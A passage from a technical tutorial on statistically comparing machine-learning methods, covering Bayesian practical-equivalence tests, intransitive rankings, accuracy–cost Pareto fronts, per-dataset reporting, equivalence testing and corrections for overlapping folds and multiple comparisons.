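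Benavoli and colleagues also extend the approach to several datasets. One of their simpler tests counts how many datasets fall into each of the three categories. With the prior settings they use elsewhere, the test adds half an imaginary dataset on which the methods tie. B's mean is higher than A's by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.20 on three datasets and lower by 0.28 on D3. All four differences fall outside a region of ±0.01, so the chance that B is better on the next dataset is 3/4.5, or 0.67.

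| Region | B better | Practically equal | A better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ±0.05 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The same posterior also gives the probability that B would beat A more often than it lost in the long run. With a region of ±0.01, that probability is 0.875, compared with B's 0.67 chance of winning on the next dataset. Someone choosing a default method for many datasets may care more about the long-run probability, but the 0.67 is the relevant number for a single new dataset.

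Readers can misread published figures in the same way. Across the 54 datasets, another of the tests gave a 90% probability that AODE was practically better than naive Bayes. But AODE led by more than a point on only 24 datasets, while the two were within a point of each other on 27 and naive Bayes led by more than a point on three. The 90% measures confidence in an overall tendency, not AODE's chance of winning on the next dataset.

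The probability also depends on the statistical model. When Benavoli and colleagues compared AODE with J48, a decision tree, one test gave a 91% probability that AODE was practically better. Another gave 46%, with a 51% probability that the two were practically equivalent. They prefer the second test because it accounts for the uncertainty in each dataset's result, while the first uses only the average differences.

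Researchers still use this kind of analysis but choose different regions. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), a paper on changing what language models learn, uses a region of ±0.01 and leaves a comparison unresolved unless one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%. It treats each combination of model and task as one observation, so that many examples from the same task don't count as independent evidence. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand software-engineering text, bases the width of the region on an effect size calculated from each pair's scores, so "practically equal" can mean something different for each pair.

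*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no region is uniquely correct and that the analyst must set the limits from experience. Researchers should therefore choose the region before seeing the results and show whether another reasonable choice would change the conclusion, as it nearly does for B.

### When pairwise comparisons form a cycle

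It's natural to assume that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X usually beats Z. That isn't always true. Suppose three methods have three equally likely scores each on one dataset:

| Method | Possible scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |

X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairs: 0.2 and 0.4 each beat 0.1, and 0.9 beats all three of Y's scores. Y likewise beats Z in five of nine pairs, and Z beats X in five of nine. Each method beats the next with probability 5/9, so no ranking can agree with all three comparisons. Mathematicians call dice with this property intransitive, and the scores here are the numbers on three such dice, (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7), divided by ten.

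More runs wouldn't remove the cycle, because the true probabilities form it. If results are independent and normally distributed, a cycle can't occur on a single dataset, because the method with the higher mean wins more than half the time. Across datasets, cycles can arise even without randomness. If three methods finish in the order X, Y, Z on one dataset, Y, Z, X on another and Z, X, Y on a third, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X on two of the three datasets each.

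One way to avoid cycles is to compare all the methods at once. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* calls the chance that a method beats all its rivals the probability of dominance. This differs from stochastic dominance, which compares whole profiles. For X, Y and Z, the probabilities are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, so X and Y tie for first place.

Ranking methods by probability of dominance can also reverse a pairwise result. In the running example, A beats C with probability 0.75, but A is the best of the three only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for C and 65% for B. When A beats C, B usually beats both, whereas C always wins on D3. The paper notes that the probabilities of dominance tend to fall as the number of methods grows, and several good methods may have similar values. A table of all the pairwise probabilities avoids this because adding a method leaves the existing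 entries unchanged. The table also shows any cycles directly.

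## Showing accuracy against model size and cost

B beats A in three quarters of the comparisons between their runs, but B's formulas have 40 nodes and A's have 10. Researchers usually show such differences by plotting each method as a point, with accuracy on one axis and size or cost on the other, and marking the methods with the best trade-offs.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For accuracy and cost:

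X dominates Y if accuracy(X) ≥ accuracy(Y) and cost(X) ≤ cost(Y), and the two methods differ on at least one of them

This is called Pareto dominance, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It compares methods on several criteria, whereas stochastic dominance compares two distributions of the same score. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates. With two criteria, such as accuracy and cost, you can find it by sorting the methods from lowest to highest cost and keeping each one that is more accurate than all those before it.

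In the example, the averages sorted by size are A (0.70 at 10 nodes), C (0.4725 at 20) and B (0.70 at 40). Neither larger model is more accurate than A, so the front contains only A.

The cheapest method is on the front, however inaccurate it is, unless an equally cheap one is more accurate. A place on the front therefore means only that no other tested method is more accurate at the same cost or less.

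The definition of a Pareto front stays the same with three criteria. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, reports task completion, harmful side effects (such as an email to the wrong person) and cost for 24 models. A model that completes fewer tasks than another and costs more can still be on the three-way front if it causes fewer harmful side effects.

Adding a criterion usually makes the front larger. In the example, suppose a reader also cares about the share of runs that reach 0.80, which is 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. Then no method dominates another, so all three are on the front. A new criterion can remove a method from the front only if another method ties with it on all the old criteria.

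### Averaging before drawing the front

Drawing the front separately for each dataset, from the mean scores, gives a different picture:

| | A (10 nodes) | C (20 nodes) | B (40 nodes) | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.76 | A, B |
| D2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 | A, B |
| D3 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.42 | A, C |
| D4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | A, B |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.4725 | 0.70 | A |

Averaging the results before finding the front removes B and C, which some users need. On data like D3, C gives a nearly perfect formula with ten more nodes than A. On data like D4, B raises R² by 0.20 with thirty more nodes. If there are too many datasets to plot one by one, a report can give the share of datasets on which each method is on the front, here 100% for A, 75% for B and 25% for C.

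The same happens with current language models. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models on ten games using the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. To keep expensive games from dominating the average cost, they divided each model's cost per turn by the average for that game, then took the geometric mean over the games. The overall front below is theirs, and the other rows follow from their ratings and costs for each game.

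| | Models on the front, from cheapest to most expensive |
|---|---|
| All games | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Chess | Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Checkers | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Poker | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |

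Gemini 3.8 Flash is on the front in chess and checkers but not overall. Gemini 4 Argon is on the overall front but none of the other three fronts. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall rating, yet in one of the ten games it had the lowest rating and the highest cost. The poker results cover only 28 models and include none of the six on the overall front. GPT-6 Luna has the lowest overall rating of all 39 models and is on the overall front because it is the cheapest.

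### Weighted sums and exchange rates

A researcher could instead combine accuracy and cost into one score:

value = accuracy − w × cost

The weight w is the amount of accuracy worth giving up to make the model one node smaller. With w = 0.004, B scores higher than A on D4 (0.74 against 0.66) and lower on D1 (0.60 against 0.66). Someone who only wants predictions might set w to 0 and choose B on both, while someone who has to explain the formula to colleagues might set it to 0.01 and choose A on both. Neither can recover accuracy and size from the published total to apply their own weight.

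The rate can also shift unnoticed when the set of tested methods changes. Suppose a method's score is its accuracy minus 0.1 times its size divided by the size of the largest method tested. On D1, A beats B, 0.675 to 0.66. Adding a method with 400 nodes makes both penalties ten times smaller, and B then wins, 0.75 to 0.6975.

Some methods on the Pareto front are not the best choice at any exchange rate between accuracy and cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran coding agents five times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Their own simple agents included Escalation, which starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails example tests, and Warming, which retries GPT-4 up to five times with increasing randomness. LDB and LATS are more elaborate agents from earlier papers.

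| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Every agent here except LATS is on the Pareto front. But a single attempt with GPT-4 is a better choice than Escalation only if saving a dollar is worth less than 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, and a better choice than Warming only if saving a dollar is worth more than 6.9 points. Both conditions can't hold at once, so at least one of the other two agents is always a better choice than the single attempt, whatever a dollar is worth.

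*AI Agents That Matter* leaves such agents off its fronts because a user can do better by mixing two others. Sending a random 76% of the problems to Warming and the rest to Escalation would solve about 91.2% for the same $1.93. Mixing works for cost, which adds up over many tasks, but not for formula size, because choosing at random between a 10-node formula and a 40-node one never produces a 25-node formula. A report should state whether its front allows mixing, because fronts that do usually have fewer members.

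### Which cost to measure

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) showed that the ranking of models can reverse when efficiency is measured differently. It compared three versions of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, including the Universal Transformer and the Switch Transformer. A Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it has few parameters but performs many operations, and it looks better when accuracy is plotted against parameters. A Switch Transformer uses only some of its many parameters for each input, so it looks better when accuracy is plotted against operations.

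*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) and *The Framework Tax* (2023) describe further limits of the common measures:

| Measure | Advantage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Easy to count | How often the model uses each one |
| Operations | Same on all hardware | Memory access, communication, and how many operations can run at once |
| Time | Matters directly to users | Differences in hardware |
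| Electricity | Measurable on the device | Carbon emissions, which depend on how the electricity was generated |
| Money | Matters directly to buyers | Later price changes |

The best measure depends on who will use the results. SRBench, for example, reports formula size and energy because its users want to understand the formulas as well as predict with them.

When methods run on different hardware, the fastest can differ from the cheapest. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (Morgunov and Batista, 2025) compared programs that plan how to make a molecule from ingredients chemists can buy. For 160 target molecules, it measured how often a program's ten best suggestions included a known route. DMS ran on a graphics processor at $1.29 an hour, and the other programs below ran on ordinary processors at about $0.18 an hour. The last column is calculated from these prices.

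| Program | Accuracy | Seconds per target | Dollars per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMS | 57.5% | 17.9 | 6.41 |
| AiZynthFinder | 41.3% | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| AiZynthFinder, longer search | 38.8% | 25.8 | 1.28 |
| Retro\*, longer search | 33.8% | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Retro\* | 33.1% | 0.8 | 0.04 |

DMS is faster than AiZynthFinder's longer search but costs five times as much. The longer search is not on the Pareto front for either cost or time, because AiZynthFinder's default search is cheaper, faster and more accurate. If the default search were left out, the longer search would be on the front for cost but not for time.

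The choice of accuracy measure matters just as much. Retro\* suggests only one route per target, so a top-ten measure puts it at a disadvantage. When only each program's first suggestion counts, DMS and Retro\* with the longer search tie at 33.8%, and DMS drops off the front because it costs about 100 times as much. Even when ten suggestions count, AiZynthFinder matches DMS at 75% on the 40 targets with the shortest known routes, though DMS leads by 52.5% to 15% on those with the longest. Morgunov and Batista warn that their measure treats a valid new route as a failure and that some cheap programs suggest chemically implausible steps. Morgunov is the main developer of DMS, and the two have released all the predictions for others to check.

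*AI Agents That Matter* recommends that people buying access to a model measure its cost in money rather than by a stand-in such as parameter count. Mistral had advertised its models by plotting performance against active parameters, the ones a model uses for each input. Mixtral 8x7B seemed to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B on that plot, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral in June 2024. Parameter count or the amount of computation may be more useful to researchers who want to know why a model works better, because prices change.

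A method's cost on a benchmark can also differ from its cost in use. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, sends a model the whole book once and asks all the questions together. Looking up relevant passages instead costs half as much. When users ask their questions one at a time, looking up passages costs less than a twentieth as much as sending the whole book, with roughly equal accuracy.

Preparation costs also matter. Kapoor and colleagues spent a few dollars searching for shorter prompts for a question-answering agent, which cut the cost per question by 41% with one model and 53% with another, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions, so whether the search is worthwhile depends on how many questions the agent will answer.

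### What AI agents cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports cost-accuracy fronts for nine agent benchmarks, based on 21,730 runs of individual tasks. On average, less than a third of the models were on a benchmark's front, partly because these fronts allow mixing. The most expensive model tested was on only one front, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on seven.

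On Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, an agent using GPT-5 completed about two percentage points more of the tasks than an agent using Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 agent cost $171, while the Claude Sonnet 4 agent cost $1,577. A ranking by accuracy alone would show the two as nearly equal.

Different models were on the front when it was based on tokens, the pieces of text that models process and produce, instead of price. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token front for three of eight benchmarks but on the price front for only one. Prices also change, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Publishing input and output token counts lets readers recalculate the front at current prices. The paper leaves out time because many agents ran in parallel and providers' rate limits would have distorted the measurements.

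By November 2026, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had 26,597 runs. Two agents tie for first place with 9.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. One uses o4-mini without tools and costs $1.74, and the other uses o3 with tools and costs $111.11. The software around a model can matter as much as the model. On a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code program scored 77.8% for $87, or 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. The best result with the benchmark's original agent was 51.1% for $412, using the older Opus 4.1. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

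Newer models show similar gaps in cost. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 464 of 555 tasks for $16.12, and Claude Opus 5 completed 459 for $191. Gemini's price is an introductory offer that expires at the end of 2026, but it would have to rise almost twelvefold to match the cost of Claude's run. The benchmark gives no cost for some open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and notes that this doesn't mean they were free. A report should list such models separately, because plotting them at zero cost would automatically put the most accurate of them on the front.

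Average cost also hides variation between attempts. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) priced the attempts of eight agents and found that the median failed attempt cost more than the median successful one for every agent. Averaging only the successful attempts would therefore understate an agent's cost. Dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of solved tasks avoids this.

### Reaching the front by chance

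A small change in a score can move a method on or off the front. The bootstrap can show how easily this happens: resample each method's runs, recompute the averages, redraw the front, and count how often each method appears on it. For the example, the shares are:

| | Average | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 49% | 74% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
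| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

B is not on the front computed from the original averages, but it is on about half of the resampled fronts. These shares are rough estimates because each dataset has only five runs.

In the retrosynthesis comparison, the longer Retro\* search is on the front because it matched a known route for 54 of the 160 targets, one more than the default search. On another set of 500 targets, the two searches tied at 22.2%, so the longer one is not on the front.

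LDB's place on the HumanEval front depends on a lead of 0.1 percentage points over Warming, or about one extra problem in five complete runs. LDB's accuracy ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% across runs, and Warming's from 92.1% to 93.9%. LDB also led by 0.6 points when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with older models, so it may have a small real advantage. The difference in cost is much clearer, since LDB's cheapest run cost $5.11 and Warming's most expensive cost $2.54.

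Chance can also keep a method off the front. In the games benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has a rating of 356 and costs 13.2 cents per turn, after the adjustment for each game. Gemini 4 Argon dominates it, with a rating of 361 at 7.2 cents, but the 95% intervals of the two ratings overlap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is about a 17% chance that Fable's true rating is higher, which would put it on the front. Gemini 3.7 Flash is off the front because GPT-6.1 Sol is stronger and 4% cheaper, so a 5% cut in Flash's price would put it on the front.

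A plot should show intervals for both accuracy and cost, and keep the methods just behind the Pareto front visible. Accuracies on the front tend to be too high because a lucky result helps a method get there. Rerunning the methods on the front with new seeds gives a fairer estimate.

### Choosing from a crowded front

A front with many criteria can contain too many methods to be useful. If the results of 39 methods were unrelated across criteria, we would expect about four methods on the front with two criteria, ten with three and seventeen with four. The easiest remedy is to leave out criteria that don't affect the decision. Partial orders can handle many criteria more formally.

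A reader can also set a limit on one criterion and choose the best method within it. In the games benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol is the best choice on a budget of five cents per turn. In the example, with a limit of 25 nodes, C is the best choice on D3 and A is the best everywhere else.

Treating small differences as ties shortens the list too. If one percentage point of accuracy doesn't matter, Warming dominates LDB. But small differences can add up. Suppose three methods score 90.0%, 89.2% and 88.4%, each cheaper than the one before. Removing every method that has a cheaper rival within one point would leave only the last, which is 1.6 points below the first. A safer rule removes a method only if a remaining method is within one point of it.

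If several methods remain, a table can show the added cost and the gain in performance at each step along the front. Gemini 4 Argon costs three times as much per turn as GPT-6.1 Sol, and its rating implies an expected score of about 62% against Sol. Gemini 4 Carbon costs almost four times as much as Argon, and its expected score against Argon is about 59%.

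## Reporting results dataset by dataset

Only the per-dataset results show that someone whose data resemble D3 should choose C, even though C has the lowest average and is not on the overall Pareto front.

### What the report contains

For the example, the main table has twelve cells. Each gives the mean of five runs, followed by a 95% bootstrap interval if the runs differ:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
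|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.76 (0.38–0.95) | 0.72 (0.36–0.90) | 0.42 (0.10–0.74) | 0.90 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The intervals warn readers not to rely on B's small leads over A on D1 and D2.

A table of results for 27 methods on 51 datasets would need 1,377 cells. A heat map, which replaces each number with a color, makes blocks of good and bad results easy to spot. If the colors show how close each method comes to the best one on that dataset, readers can't tell whether the best method did well, so the map should also give the best score on each dataset. Colors don't show uncertainty either, so the full table with intervals belongs in an appendix or online.

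Patterns are easier to see if the report groups datasets by properties known before the experiment, such as size or noise. Suppose D3 comes from an exact physical formula and the other three datasets are noisy measurements. C scores 0.99 on the exact dataset and averages 0.30 on the noisy ones, while B scores 0.42 and averages 0.79. A reader with exact data would know to try C, but one dataset isn't enough to conclude that C did well because the data had no noise.

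The report should also link to a file with one row per run. In the example, the file would have sixty rows, each giving the method, dataset, seed, score, formula size, running time and whether the run finished. Readers can then compute any other summary.

### When gains and losses cancel

Grouping can reveal strengths that an overall score hides. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reanalyzed the results of 16 image models on VTAB's 19 tasks. The tasks fall into three groups: natural images, specialized images such as medical scans, and structured tasks such as judging an object's orientation or distance. A model called Rotation came sixth overall but first on structured tasks:

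| Accuracy (%) | Natural | Specialized | Structured | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-Rotation-100%, first overall | 73.6 | 83.1 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| Rotation, sixth overall | 53.7 | 78.6 | 57.3 | 60.4 |

Rotation's lead on structured tasks is small compared with its deficit on natural images. Rotation comes out ahead only if structured tasks get at least about 87% of the weight, with the rest split evenly between the other two groups. The intervals around the two structured scores don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test images, not variation from retraining. Longjohn and colleagues also had to simulate the individual answers from the published accuracies because they didn't have the originals.

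Gains and losses can also cancel within one dataset. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a program that finds flaws, such as pen marks and blurred areas, in microscope images of tissue. The original description left some details open, so they trained several versions. The table compares one of them with a baseline that lacks the program's main addition. Sensitivity is the share of flawed pixels that the program finds, precision is the share of flagged pixels that are flawed, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

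| | Baseline | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, pen marks | 0.487 | 0.606 |
| Sensitivity, out-of-focus areas | 0.891 | 0.851 |
| Sensitivity, all flaws | 0.699 | 0.732 |
| Precision | 0.648 | 0.628 |
| F1 | 0.673 | 0.676 |

The variant found 12 percentage points more of the pen marks and 4 points less of the out-of-focus areas, yet F1 hardly changed. Moutselos and Maglogiannis explain that the loss on out-of-focus areas cancels the gain on pen marks because out-of-focus areas make up about half of the flawed pixels. This is only part of the explanation, because overall sensitivity still rose by 3 points and lower precision offset most of that gain.

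Their study also shows how a breakdown can mislead. The program scores only areas that it recognizes as tissue, and this step removed 41% of the out-of-focus pixels but only 3% of the air-bubble pixels. For another version, the out-of-focus sensitivity of 0.892 would drop to 0.527 if the removed pixels counted as misses. The test set has 24 slides, but four of them contain 70% of the scored flaws. Moutselos and Maglogiannis measure this concentration with the effective sample size:

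effective sample size = (sum of the slides' weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

When each slide is weighted by its number of flawed pixels, the data provide roughly as much information as six equally weighted slides. A breakdown should therefore state how many independent cases each group contains and what share of them the evaluation scored.

### Releasing the results behind the averages

Readers can check a breakdown, or make a different one, only if they have the underlying results. In 2023, Burnell and fifteen co-authors proposed four guidelines:

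1. Break down performance by features of the problem that are likely to affect it, and explain how you computed any averages.
2. Design benchmarks that vary these features systematically, and label each test case with them.
3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each test case, ideally keeping runs and validation splits separate.
4. Publish the labels and features of the test cases so that others can do their own analyses.

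One breast-cancer screening system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The overall score doesn't show that the radiologists could catch some of the system's errors.

Burnell and his co-authors concede that labeling test cases takes work and that privacy sometimes prevents researchers from releasing results. Researchers may also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up analyses first. The authors suggest that journals and funders require researchers to release their results, and that researchers get credit when others reuse those results.

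A 2018 analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. More recent evidence comes from other kinds of samples, so it can't show how that percentage has changed, but it does show that sharing has become easier and is still far from routine.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) introduced a common file format and a public database for AI evaluation results. The database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but results for individual test cases are optional. The part that includes them covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks, with results for only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs (*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, 2026). *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced another archive, OpenEval, which has 10.7 million responses from 444 models. The paper points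 out that every evaluation already produces results for individual test cases, but researchers routinely discard them after computing the averages.

Many published claims can't be checked. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. None included individual results for the tasks they covered. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, used average scores because many of the benchmarks had no individual results available. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that 96.5% of the results they collected lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

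Released results can expose errors that an average would hide. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each score with the official one. On one reasoning test, the official records for the Pythia model contained only blank answers, all scored zero. In the rerun, the model gave real answers and scored low but above zero. Pythia would have looked bad at reasoning to anyone who saw only the official average.

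### Where a model is irreplaceable

Tschalzev and colleagues used TabArena's published detailed results to examine where each of 27 models succeeds and fails on 51 tabular datasets. TabArena uses repeated three-part cross-validation, which produces an error for each model on each test part, or fold. For each dataset, Tschalzev and colleagues find the model with the lowest average error, then test whether it is significantly better than each of the others. The peak set consists of this best model and the models it doesn't significantly beat.

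| Label | Condition on a given dataset |
|---|---|
| Irreplaceable | The only model in the peak set |
| Sufficient | In the peak set with at least one other model |
| Fallible | Significantly worse than the model with median performance |
| Redundant | Neither in the peak set nor fallible |

In their counts, sufficiency also includes the datasets on which a model is irreplaceable.

The test is a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a 5% significance level:

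1. Subtract one model's error from the other's on each fold.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the differences that favor the better model.
4. Calculate how often a sum at least this large would arise if each difference were equally likely to favor either model.

Nine of the 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. TabICLv2 was irreplaceable on nine datasets and CatBoost on three. Another of the nine models, TabSTAR, may have benefited from having some of the datasets in its pretraining data. RealMLP led the leaderboard when TabArena came out, but in this analysis it was never irreplaceable and reached the peak set on only two datasets. It was strongest at avoiding failure, where it ranked second.

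Tschalzev and colleagues added hypothetical models to the leaderboard to see what the overall measures reward. A model that ranked sixth on every dataset came first by both Elo and average rank. Another ranked first on some datasets and last on the rest, and even when it was first on more than half, it missed the top ten on four of the five leaderboard measures.

The average rank shows why. There are 28 models including the invented one, so a model that is first on 55% of the datasets and last on the others has an average rank of 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 28 = 13.2. It would have to win on about 81% of the datasets to match the steady model's average of 6. The harmonic mean rank was the exception among the five measures because it rewards first places much more than it penalizes last places. It gives the specialist a score of 1.8 and the steady model a score of 6, where lower is better.

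For a new dataset, Tschalzev and colleagues suggest first trying a model that rarely fails, then one that is often sufficient, and then the specialist models.

The labels depend on which models are included. If someone added an exact copy of C to the example, neither C nor its copy would be irreplaceable on D3. To credit models that reached a given performance first, Tschalzev and colleagues also added the models in order of release. TabPFNv2 would have been irreplaceable on 17 datasets when it came out. On nine datasets, no newer model improved on the older ones.

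### Applying the labels to the example

With five runs per dataset, the best method is significantly better than a rival only if it wins all five. The chance of that happening between equal methods is 1/32, or 0.031. If it loses even the run with the smallest difference, the p-value is at least 2/32, or 0.063. The results are:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sufficient | Sufficient | Redundant | Redundant |
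| B | Sufficient | Sufficient | Redundant | Irreplaceable |
| C | Sufficient and fallible | Sufficient and fallible | Irreplaceable | Fallible |

C has the lowest average but is irreplaceable on D3, and B is irreplaceable on D4. A is never the best method, but it is sufficient on D1 and D2 because B's lead there isn't significant.

C is labelled both "sufficient" and "fallible" on D1 and D2, which shows a weakness in the definitions. B has the best mean on both datasets, but one of its runs scored 0, below C's 0.30. B therefore doesn't significantly beat C, so C enters the peak set. C is also fallible because A, the median method, beats it in every run. With more runs, B would significantly beat C if its failure rate stayed at about one in five, and C would lose the "sufficient" label.

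### No significant difference is not equality

A and B are both sufficient on D1, but they are not interchangeable. A always scores 0.70, while B scores either 0.95 or 0. Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge this problem but treat a non-significant result as close enough to equal performance.

To support a claim of equality, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, and claim equivalence only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Singh recommends this test for compressed language models and calculates how many test cases it needs:

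cases needed = [2.4865 × √(share of cases on which exactly one model is right) / margin]²

Singh tested two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 math problems, using five random samples of the data that guide the compression. The average accuracies were 74.3% and 73.7%, but on 9.1% of the problems only the first version was right, and on 8.5% only the second was. Singh therefore recommends publishing the share of changed answers and the individual results alongside the difference in accuracy. Singh also gives a formula for the number of problems needed to confirm that two models' accuracies are equivalent within a chosen margin. For these two versions and a margin of two percentage points, it requires 2,730 problems. Singh intended this number to give an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true accuracies are equal, but the actual chance is about 60%, because the data must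 rule out a difference beyond either end of the margin. Replacing 2.4865 with 2.9265 in the formula gives 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems.

### Overlapping folds

The Wilcoxon test also assumes independent folds, so the overlapping training sets of cross-validation make it find too many differences. Benavoli and colleagues describe a corrected t-test by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio that allows for the overlap:

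t = mean difference / √[s² × (1/n + test size / training size)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the total number of folds across all repetitions. The ordinary t-test leaves out the second fraction. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 differences, a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040, where each test set is one ninth the size of its training set. The correction raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091.

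The correction would be large for TabArena too. On small datasets, TabArena repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times, which gives 30 folds, each with a test set half the size of its training set. The correction raises the term in parentheses from 1/30 to 1/30 + 1/2, which makes the term 16 times as large and the standard error four times as large. A test that allowed for the overlap would probably label fewer models irreplaceable or fallible and more models sufficient.

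More repetitions don't solve the problem, because they shrink only the first fraction. The correction is also an approximation, since the results alone don't allow an unbiased estimate of the correlation between folds. The corrected test can also miss real differences. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) applied it to three networks on small samples of medical images. A single cross-validation run identified the better network far more often than the test confirmed the difference. Researchers with plenty of data can avoid the overlap by training on separate samples.

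### Many datasets, many chances of error

Testing 20 groups for differences in performance at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false difference, if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. Burnell and his co-authors therefore recommend choosing the important groups in advance and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Two corrections are common. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

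- Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 × its position / m, and accepts it and all smaller ones. This keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%, so it usually accepts more results.

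Benavoli and colleagues published p-values for naive Bayes against AODE on 54 datasets, using the corrected t-test. They note that combining such results requires a further correction, and applying the two methods to their table shows how much this matters:

| Correction for 54 comparisons | Datasets with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 15 |
| Holm | 12 or 13, depending on rounding in the table |

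Both methods drop the hepatitis dataset, where the difference was smaller than one percentage point.

The risk of falsely calling a model irreplaceable depends on how many models are truly tied for best. If two equally good models are well ahead of the rest, the test checks only whether the one that scored higher is better. Either model could score higher by chance, so the test finds a false difference about 10% of the time instead of 5%. On 51 such datasets, about five would seem to have an irreplaceable model, even with independent folds. False claims become rarer when more models are tied at the top, because the apparent winner has to beat all of them. Tschalzev and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis at several significance levels, and suggest correcting for multiple tests as a more cautious option.

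A correction can also make a small experiment inconclusive. If irreplaceability on each of the four datasets counts as a separate claim, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0125. Five runs can't produce a p-value below 0.031, so neither C on D3 nor B on D4 would pass. Seven runs would be enough if the best method won all of them, since 1/128 is about 0.008.

Some studies combine several of these remedies. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) corrects for overlapping folds, applies Holm's method, and sets a margin in advance for judging whether a smaller set of genetic measurements performs nearly as well as a larger one.

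### Hierarchical models

Researchers can analyze all the datasets together instead of testing each one separately. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* does this for two methods at a time. It treats the true difference between the methods on each dataset as a draw from a common distribution, and the fold results as noisy, correlated measurements of that difference.

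The estimate for each dataset then moves toward the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In a simplified version where the variances are known:

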